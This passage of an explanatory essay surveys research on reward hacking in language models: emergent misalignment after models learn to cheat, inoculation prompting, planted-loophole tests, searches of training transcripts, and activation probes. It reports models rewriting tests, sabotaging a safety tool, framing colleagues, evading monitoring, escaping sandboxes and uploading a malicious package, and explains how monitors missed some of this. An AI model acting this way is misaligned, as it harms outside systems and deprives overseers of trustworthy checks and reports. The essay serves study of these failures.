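| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty therefore accounted for most of the effect.

A fixed habit would not change when the grader's and leadership's preferences were swapped, so this result is better evidence of something like a motive than excuses in a model's reasoning are. But it can't show whether the model treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They also studied only one o3 run, mostly on short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

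The study also doesn't refute Turner, because it measures sensitivity to the grader, while his reward optimiser would have to reliably prefer reward to completing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same team, includes one example close to this. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But the researchers chose their transcripts to illustrate the behaviour, so this answer doesn't establish a general preference.

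### Which remedies still work

Blame loses the most force. Disgrace can change how an official behaves later and warn colleagues, but a reprimand affects a model only if it appears in a prompt or developers turn it into a reward or training example. Blame can still influence the developers who choose the reward and decide whether to fix it.

Appeals to ethics still have some effect when written as clear instructions. The instruction Ozer and Nti added worked better than their warning about an auditor. During training, though, if rollouts that ignore an instruction score higher, the updates will gradually teach the policy to ignore it.

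Severely punishing a few offenders can deter other people, but it doesn't deter a policy that doesn't represent its grader. For such a policy, frequent checks do more than rare, heavy penalties. Threats may become somewhat more effective as models come to reason about graders, as the late o3 checkpoint's response to a belief about honesty suggests, but the resulting good behaviour would depend on that belief. Such a model would resemble Bevan and Hood's "reactive gamers", who cheat when they have both reason and opportunity, so developers would have to test it when it doesn't expect to be graded.

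## Does gaming learned on one task spread to others?

When a teacher alters answer sheets, the cheating spreads to other teachers only if they copy it or somebody tells them to do it. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every task, so an update that reinforces hard-coded answers in the median task also changes, at least slightly, how the model plays chess, answers emails or talks about its own goals.

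The size of this side effect depends on how far the two tasks rely on the weights in the same way. Let g_A be the gradient that raises the log-probability of a rewarded exploit on task A, and g_B the gradient that would raise the log-probability of some response on task B. After one small update that reinforces the exploit,

change in ln(probability of the response on B) ≈ step size × advantage × (g_A · g_B)

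The dot product g_A · g_B is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. Reinforcing an exploit on one task can therefore make cheating on another more likely, have no effect on it, or make it less likely. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens in a large model.

Researchers have often seen gaming learned on one task spread, at least in part, to other scored tasks. Only some models have gone on to general misconduct that no score rewards, such as framing a colleague or weakening a safety tool.

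### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). That model had imitated bad examples it was given, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in a model that had learned to cheat through rewards.

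The original researchers first made sure that the model knew three exploits, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 attempt to reproduce their work by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program before the tests ran while signalling success, or rewrite the test report to show a pass. In one version, the researchers described the exploits in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a task. In the other, they trained the model on invented articles, papers and blog posts about the exploits, mixed with ordinary text. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

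According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that learned to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. The researchers had not trained or instructed it to deceive anyone.

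MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three remedies. Preventing the reward hacking worked, but developers can't count on finding every loophole. Safety training based on human feedback, when it used chat-like prompts, eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70 per cent of it on some *agentic* tests, in which the model acts through tools. More varied safety training did better. The third remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, cut misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent.

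### Why permission to cheat can help

In this last remedy, *inoculation prompting*, developers add a sentence to the system prompt during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove it before they use the model. In Anthropic's experiment, the inoculated model still learned to cheat on its coding tasks, but it showed much less of the wider misconduct. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misconduct worse. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it now uses the method as a backstop when it trains Claude.

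A likely explanation is that writing the same code is disobedient if the prompt warned against cheating, but not if the prompt allowed it. If pretraining has linked disobedience to villainy, reinforcing cheating after a warning will also reinforce other villainous behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism on harmless traits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both traits. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When tested without that sentence, the resulting model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals.

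They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. A simple policy with one logit per behaviour shows how this could work. Reinforcing a behaviour of probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p. If a prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

Two further results support this account. A prompt that resembled a successful one but left out the insecure code gave no protection against emergent misalignment. And after the researchers taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A parallel paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), found that the prompts that best elicited a bad behaviour before training also protected best against it.

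These were experiments in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which rollouts the model produces, so a prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to start cheating earlier. Golechha and colleagues' models began to cheat soonest when prompted to do so.

Even after inoculation, certain cues in a prompt can still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The fine-tuned model later gave some misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model gave none under the same prompts. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

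Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code nearly removed the problem, leaving a rate of 0.41 per cent with that prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

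The remaining risk is probably smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own outputs and usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two factors separately, without using reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they restored the prompt after training, a model trained on its own wrong answers was misaligned in 11.6 per cent of responses, compared with 21.6 per cent for one trained on another model's answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 per cent when the training examples included reasoning, compared with 18.4 per cent in an earlier run without it. Because these experiments did not use reinforcement learning, and Anthropic tested its inoculated model without the training prompt, it is unclear how much conditional misalignment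 remained in that model.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) takes another approach, which doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance. It uses a *regulariser*, an extra term that restrains what training changes. Without the regulariser, a model gamed its coding tests in 49.8 per cent of responses under the system prompt used in training. The regulariser suppressed the gaming under all four system prompts tested and kept the gain in accuracy.

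### Misconduct that depends on a grader

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable. They intended the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, to show what could plausibly happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

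Hacker-Opus learned to game its training tasks and then did much worse things in simulations. In security exercises it broke out of its permitted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it attacked an outside target after describing it as real. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack in these exercises. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give dangerous advice that it expected a grader to favour, and to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

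That comparison links the attacks to the training but doesn't isolate the effect of the reward hacking. Hacker-Opus had also received much more reinforcement learning than its starting checkpoint, and long practice at tasks might make a model more persistent even if it were rewarded only for real solutions. A model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would be a better control.

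When there was no clear grader, or nothing to gain from misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, undermined a safety tool. Hacker-Opus's reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader, which made it more like the reward-seeking late o3 checkpoint.

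A developer could therefore run standard alignment tests on such a model and find very little wrong. The researchers tentatively think reward hacking contributed to recent security incidents involving frontier models. However, Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning in one of these incidents and could not identify a single root cause in training.

### Open models cheat more consistently than they misbehave

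Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the 2025 experiment with open models. They used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters, and gave them programming problems with the same three exploits.

When the system prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When the models had instead learned about the exploits from roughly 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

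The cheating spread unevenly. In one test, the model works for a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then invent a violation. In another, it can interfere with a planned system for monitoring AI. The table gives the share of misaligned responses in the four runs that learned to cheat after training on documents.

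| Run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Misaligned answers to standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

The model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials, which is alarming, but its answers to the standard questions hardly suggest a generally malicious character. Cheating doesn't explain all of that figure, either. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way with the exploits disabled, and the smaller Olmo control also became slightly more misaligned. The invented documents had made Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model more misaligned before any reinforcement learning.

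The original tests also sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or philosophical discussion as misalignment, so Golechha and colleagues wrote a stricter rubric and dropped two of the six tests. Their results for inoculation were unclear. In six runs with different prompts, the rates of framing and of disrupted monitoring were highest under inoculation prompts.

A later replication came closer to Anthropic's result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the exploits in the prompt, with five runs per condition. Misalignment rose as the models learned to reward hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. With inoculation prompts, the models hacked just as thoroughly but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never hacked. Emergent misalignment from reward hacking and the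 benefit of inoculation are therefore not unique to Claude.

### A study that found almost no wider misconduct

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b no documents or hints about exploits and let them find their own. The coding environments needed more than a handful of different exploits, many of which depended on the particular problem. GPT-OSS still found a shortcut that worked widely, replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

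Both models became frequent reward hackers, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. The trained models also cheated more often than the original models on some tasks outside the training set, including a chess environment and tasks unrelated to programming. In a test where a model could obtain extra processors to speed up a calculation, GPT-OSS instead did the long calculations before the timer started.

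But the spread was patchy. In some new environments, the models tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the file that computed the reward, but they usually didn't look for it. The few times they found it, they gamed it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but no general drive to get reward.

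They found almost no general misconduct. On the standard questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed around 1 per cent. On Anthropic's six tests, scores stayed near zero for both models, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training.

They also tried to provoke emergent misalignment by reversing the inoculation. Partway through training, they added a warning that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Reward fell for a while as the model complied, then recovered as it went back to cheating. The warning never appeared in its reasoning, and its scores on the misalignment tests barely changed. Anthropic's strict prompts had made its model much worse, so prohibiting cheating doesn't affect every model the same way.

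### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi and GPT-OSS both became emergently misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples. The two models may still respond differently to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs.

Learning a wider variety of exploits could affect how far gaming spreads, but researchers disagree about whether it would increase or reduce the spread. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models just memorised three tricks, and that a wider range would force a model to learn a general habit of seeking reward. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model with only a few tricks might come to see itself as a cheat, while one with many might treat them as separate skills. Hacker-Opus trained on 80 environments and became an extreme reward-seeker, which favours the first view. But it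 was probably also much more capable and trained for much longer, and either could account for the difference.

Yudelson and Ivanov's tests may also have missed conditional misalignment, which might appear only on prompts that resemble the training tasks. A reader commenting on their study asked whether they had tried such prompts. Training details also matter. Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment in runs without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt, so they may have learned less from the cheating, or the tests may have been less able to detect what they had learned. Yudelson and Ivanov used no KL penalty, so this doesn't explain their result, but they say their training may have been too weak.

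Another possibility is that advance knowledge changes what a model learns from cheating. Documents about reward hacking group many tricks under that name, and many treat it as a danger. After reading them, a model may learn "I am a reward hacker" from its rewards, when it might otherwise learn only that a certain line of code works. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, earlier work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, showed that documents which discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make a model hack more or less. But documents can't be essential, because Anthropic's model and several of the open ones became misaligned after reading about the exploits only in a prompt, which may have served the same purpose.

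Jose and Stastny tested how far documents can control the association. They reasoned that if a sentence of permission protects a model, teaching it beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable might protect it through later training that nobody supervises. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks.

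After training on the hackable coding problems, the model that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. On a combined score of ten measures, where higher is worse, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division separates them this far in this direction, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. One of the inoculation prompts also became unreliable on the model that had read the documents, although the prompt repeated the documents' message.

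The documents did have an effect in a second experiment, for which Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 of them claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After a model trained on these documents learned to hack, it more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Learning to hack without the documents did not cause this change. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as a link between cheating and malice that the model learned in pretraining. The documents may even have strengthened that link by mentioning reward hacking so often.

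The experiment tested only one model, with four or five runs per condition, and larger or better-targeted sets of documents might work. But it shows that a model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicts what the model will learn from cheating. It doesn't explain why a sentence in the training prompt worked when 200 million tokens of documents with much the same message did not.

Published results may also exaggerate how common emergent misalignment is. Another reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's study wrote that several unpublished attempts to produce it by rewarding cheating had failed, both before and after Anthropic's 2025 paper. The claim is hard to check, but it fits with Golechha and colleagues' difficulty producing the effect consistently.

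## Do complete training records make gaming easier to catch?

Developers can correct gaming only if they notice it. A training run can leave a nearly complete record, whereas institutions' records are patchy. Chicago's public schools are a useful comparison because they kept an unusually detailed record of pupils' answers, and two economists worked out how much cheating they could detect from it.

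### Answer sheets in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt studied a multiple-choice test that Chicago's elementary pupils took every spring. They had each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000 and looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had tampered with a class's results.

One sign was a jump in scores that didn't last. Pupils whose teacher corrects their answers learn nothing from it, so they should gain a lot that year and very little the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes from 0 to 1 by their average gain in each year and calculated

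(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If a gifted teacher produced the same jump and the class still ranks 0.60 the next year, it scores only 1.06.

The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers for many pupils. To detect this, the researchers estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, then searched every class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether classmates' answers matched unusually often, whether the matches were concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

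An honest class can have suspicious answer patterns or a short-lived jump in test scores. The two were largely unrelated across most classes, but the frequency of short-lived jumps rose sharply among classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the extra jumps to cheating and estimated that it occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year.

The researchers then altered real answers to see how much the method missed. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the change only 4 per cent of the time. With six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60 per cent of cases, or 34 per cent if the corrections were scattered. It was also unlikely to detect a teacher who only allowed extra time. The researchers never saw the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for erasures, which might have shown whether a teacher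 had altered answers or given them out.

In 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt choose classes to retest with safeguards against cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that the most suspicious classes had gained 28.8 points in reading, twice the district's average, and lost 16.2 of them on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns lost nothing in reading. The method therefore worked well on the classes it flagged. But the researchers estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year, and the district could afford at most 120 retests, including those of honest classes for comparison. The district also retested four classes because of anonymous tips. Their reading scores fell by 6.8 points, although none had looked suspicious enough for the researchers to select.

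### What a training run can record

Jacob and Levitt had to infer tampering from its effects, but a training log can record the tampering itself. For a typical task, the log can include the prompt, every file the model opened, every command and its output, the final code and the score. If the model overwrote the test file, such a log includes the command that did it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act.

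Developers can also cut a log off at any action, change a line, and let the model continue from there, as many times as they like. Nobody could rerun a Chicago teacher's decisions with one fact changed.

Complete training records are hard to check because there is so much to read. The run described earlier, which used a small model on short maths problems, produced 76,800 rollouts. At five minutes per rollout, one person would need 6,400 hours to read them all, or about three years of full-time work. Developers therefore have to use software for most of the reading, and they have to specify what it looks for.

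### Loopholes planted on purpose

One way around this is to plant a loophole whose use a simple program can recognise. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. They let the model browse a simulated file system while it played, and hid something useful there. In some games it was the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games it was the opponent's instructions, or a file whose contents would be added to what the opponent read each turn. Every action passed through the researchers' program, which flagged any use of the loophole, so no human or judge model had to interpret it.

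The tests covered 12 finished models, with five runs of three consecutive games in each environment. On average, a model used a planted loophole in 17.2 per cent of runs.

| Planted loophole | Average across models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
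| Writing to the opponent's prompt | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Of the twelve models, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often but wrote to its opponent's prompt most often, so a developer who planted only bugs would have judged it the safest. Some of these figures come from only about 25 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that used the hidden solution once almost always did so again, which gives a monitor several chances to catch it. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

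An automatic flag is reliable only for the loophole it was built to detect. Roth and colleagues' program counts opening the hidden solution as a hack even if the model then ignores it, and it does not flag exploits that nobody planted.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar test that can run during training. EleutherAI wrote roughly 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of flawed checking program, each open to a different exploit. A secure checker scores the same answers. If the flawed checker passes 60 per cent of answers and the secure one passes 45 per cent, the 15-point gap estimates the share that wrongly passed. Many of these answers were code with ordinary bugs that the flawed checker tested too lightly to catch, so the gap overstated the number of exploits that looked deliberate.

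EleutherAI also proposes *canaries*, easily hackable problems that developers would add to a model's regular evaluations as an early warning of hacking. It reports no results for them. The Qwen 3 models it trained with reinforcement learning learned to hack so slowly that there was little to detect, unless they were prompted to look for hacks.

A canary can warn of other exploits only if a model that learns some exploits also tends to use others. The paper's fine-tuning experiments trained models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others, without asking them to hack. GPT-OSS 20B exploited the new loopholes in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in below 5 per cent, so a canary would probably be more useful with GPT-OSS than with Qwen.

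### Searching 481 million transcripts

Planted loopholes don't help catch behaviour that nobody anticipated, so developers have to search ordinary records for it. Anthropic did this shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began checking its own evaluations on 23 July 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

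The exercises asked Claude to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. This happened during evaluations rather than training, and attacking a stranger's systems goes well beyond ordinary reward hacking. But the transcripts are the same kind of record as training logs, so the search is a fair test of how useful such records are.

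The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months, but neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed. Once Anthropic searched the transcripts for internet access, it found the incidents within a day.

Anthropic's first search, which it had left largely to AI agents, missed a fourth incident, according to the company's September assessment. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

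Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how many incidents a scan misses. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also learned from the known cases what to look for. The first scan might have missed a model that hard-coded its answers without using the internet. Jacob and Levitt could measure how much cheating their method missed because they had planted the cheating themselves, and developers could test a transcript search in the same way.

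### Reading the same transcript twice

Investigators who find a transcript still have to work out what it means. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that description, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

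Experiments on the transcripts had changed its view. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it admitted this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route.

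The model's written reasoning could mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran the transcript through one of its monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor classed the actions as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But in another incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it had noticed. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

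Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. That rate is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but it suggests that the behaviour wasn't rare under those conditions.

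### Using the records to change training

Anthropic also searched its training logs for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes. In the most common form, the model decided it could ignore a rule because the tests wouldn't check it.

In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. A reviewer who read 1,000 episodes at random would have had a 78 per cent chance of seeing no examples. But these episodes were concentrated in tasks on mock websites, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. Searching for such episodes could therefore lead developers to environments that needed repair.

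The best evidence that changing the environments helps comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a copy with more *alignment environments*. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. A judge model scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

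Later models also did better. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scale, and in the new security exercise they did something severely harmful in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. The reason is harder to identify because much else changed between models. Progress also wasn't steady, since Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, had averaged only about 2.4. Anthropic built the scenarios around failures it had seen in Mythos 5 and other models, which may make newer models look better.

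Repairing environments also takes attention. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes the company as saying that some of them would stay paused until someone could review them manually.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Written reasoning is the part of the record with no counterpart in Chicago, and it may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does.

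The trend could continue for reasons unrelated to evasion. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says that Astra's design worried safety experts, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour would explain the difference, but if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, Astra might also have received fewer flags because its reasoning revealed less. The log would still contain the commands and file changes, but OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit models that don't depend on what the models write, and signals inside the network are one candidate.

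## What can access to the weights reveal about learned gaming?

A school inspector can read a teacher's files and watch a lesson, but the teacher will probably behave differently during the visit and can keep her motives to herself. A developer who holds a model's weights, by contrast, can run the same policy on any input as often as she likes, and no memory carries over between runs. She can read the signals inside the network during each run and compare them across checkpoints. She can also change a signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

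So far these methods have worked well on known kinds of gaming, and in one experiment they detected signs of it long before it became common. There is much less evidence that they can find unknown kinds, and simpler methods often do nearly as well.

### A probe and an autoencoder on the median task

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every fragment of text. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list typically has about 4,000 entries.

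An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Suppose a developer has many rollouts of the median task and has labelled each as an honest repair or a set of hard-coded answers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each list has only two entries. The activations average (3, 1) in the hard-coded rollouts and (1, 2) in the honest ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1), which points from honest repairs towards hard-coding. To score a new rollout with activations (2.5, 1), the developer multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

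score = (2 × 2.5) + (−1 × 1) = 4

The average hard-coded rollout scores 5 and the average honest one scores 0. With a threshold halfway between them, the probe flags the new rollout. The developer must then test the probe on other problems, because it may be detecting something else the hard-coded rollouts shared, such as their length.

A probe needs labelled examples, so the developer must already know what she is looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels. It learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. In the version that *IR³* (2026) uses, the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. It might rebuild the activations of the new rollout as

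(2.5, 1) = 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Suppose the feature (1, 0) responds to code that returns a fixed answer for one particular input, and (1, 1) responds to Python functions in general. The first contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the probe's score, and the second contributes 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. Most of the score therefore comes from a feature relevant to hard-coding. If most of it had come from the general feature, the developer would have reason to distrust the probe. *IR³* uses the same arithmetic to find which features raise the score in a reconstructed reward function.

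Neither tool shows that a signal causes the hard-coding. To test that, the developer can *ablate* the probe's direction, which means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

(2.5, 1) − (4 ÷ 5) × (2, −1) = (0.9, 1.8)

Here 4 is the rollout's score and 5 is the squared length of the direction. The new activations score 0, and the model continues from them. If the model now tends to repair the function, the direction probably helped produce the exploit. If it hard-codes as often as before, the probe has probably found something that accompanies the exploit without helping produce it. Developers can also *steer* the model by adding a direction to its activations.

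### Detecting hacks as a model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) combined both tools in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they trained several *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. They trained one adapter on ordinary instructions, one on a published collection of reward-hacking examples, and four on mixtures in which 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the examples showed hacking.

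Their monitor applied a sparse autoencoder to each of the last four layers and a linear classifier to its features. The classifiers estimated the probability of hacking for every fragment of text, and the monitor flagged a response if the average probability exceeded one half. The researchers trained the monitor only on the two unmixed adapters, not on the four mixtures. In all three families, the average probability rose with the share of hacking data, though it levelled off in Qwen.

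The researchers then compared the monitor's flags with the judgments of GPT-4o, which read only the finished answers. To measure agreement, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of hacks that the monitor flagged. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
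| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These scores can't show that the monitor is better than a judge that reads the output, because GPT-4o's verdicts were treated as correct and any disagreement with them counted as the monitor's error. F1 also depends on how common hacks are. If GPT-4o had judged four-fifths of an adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have scored 0.89.

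When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the signal varied by model family. In Llama it was strongest early and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late in the adapters with 5 or 10 per cent hacking data and was more even in the others. The signal was also stronger with reasoning than with direct answers in the Llama and Falcon adapters that had little hacking data. Wilhelm and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

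An early signal could let a developer stop a rollout before it does damage. But Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that the labels in this study identify which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text contained a hack. An adapter trained on hacking examples may also write in a different style, starting with the first word, and a classifier could learn to recognise that style. Llama's early signal may therefore show which adapter was running rather than that the model had begun a hack.

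### Is it better than reading the code?

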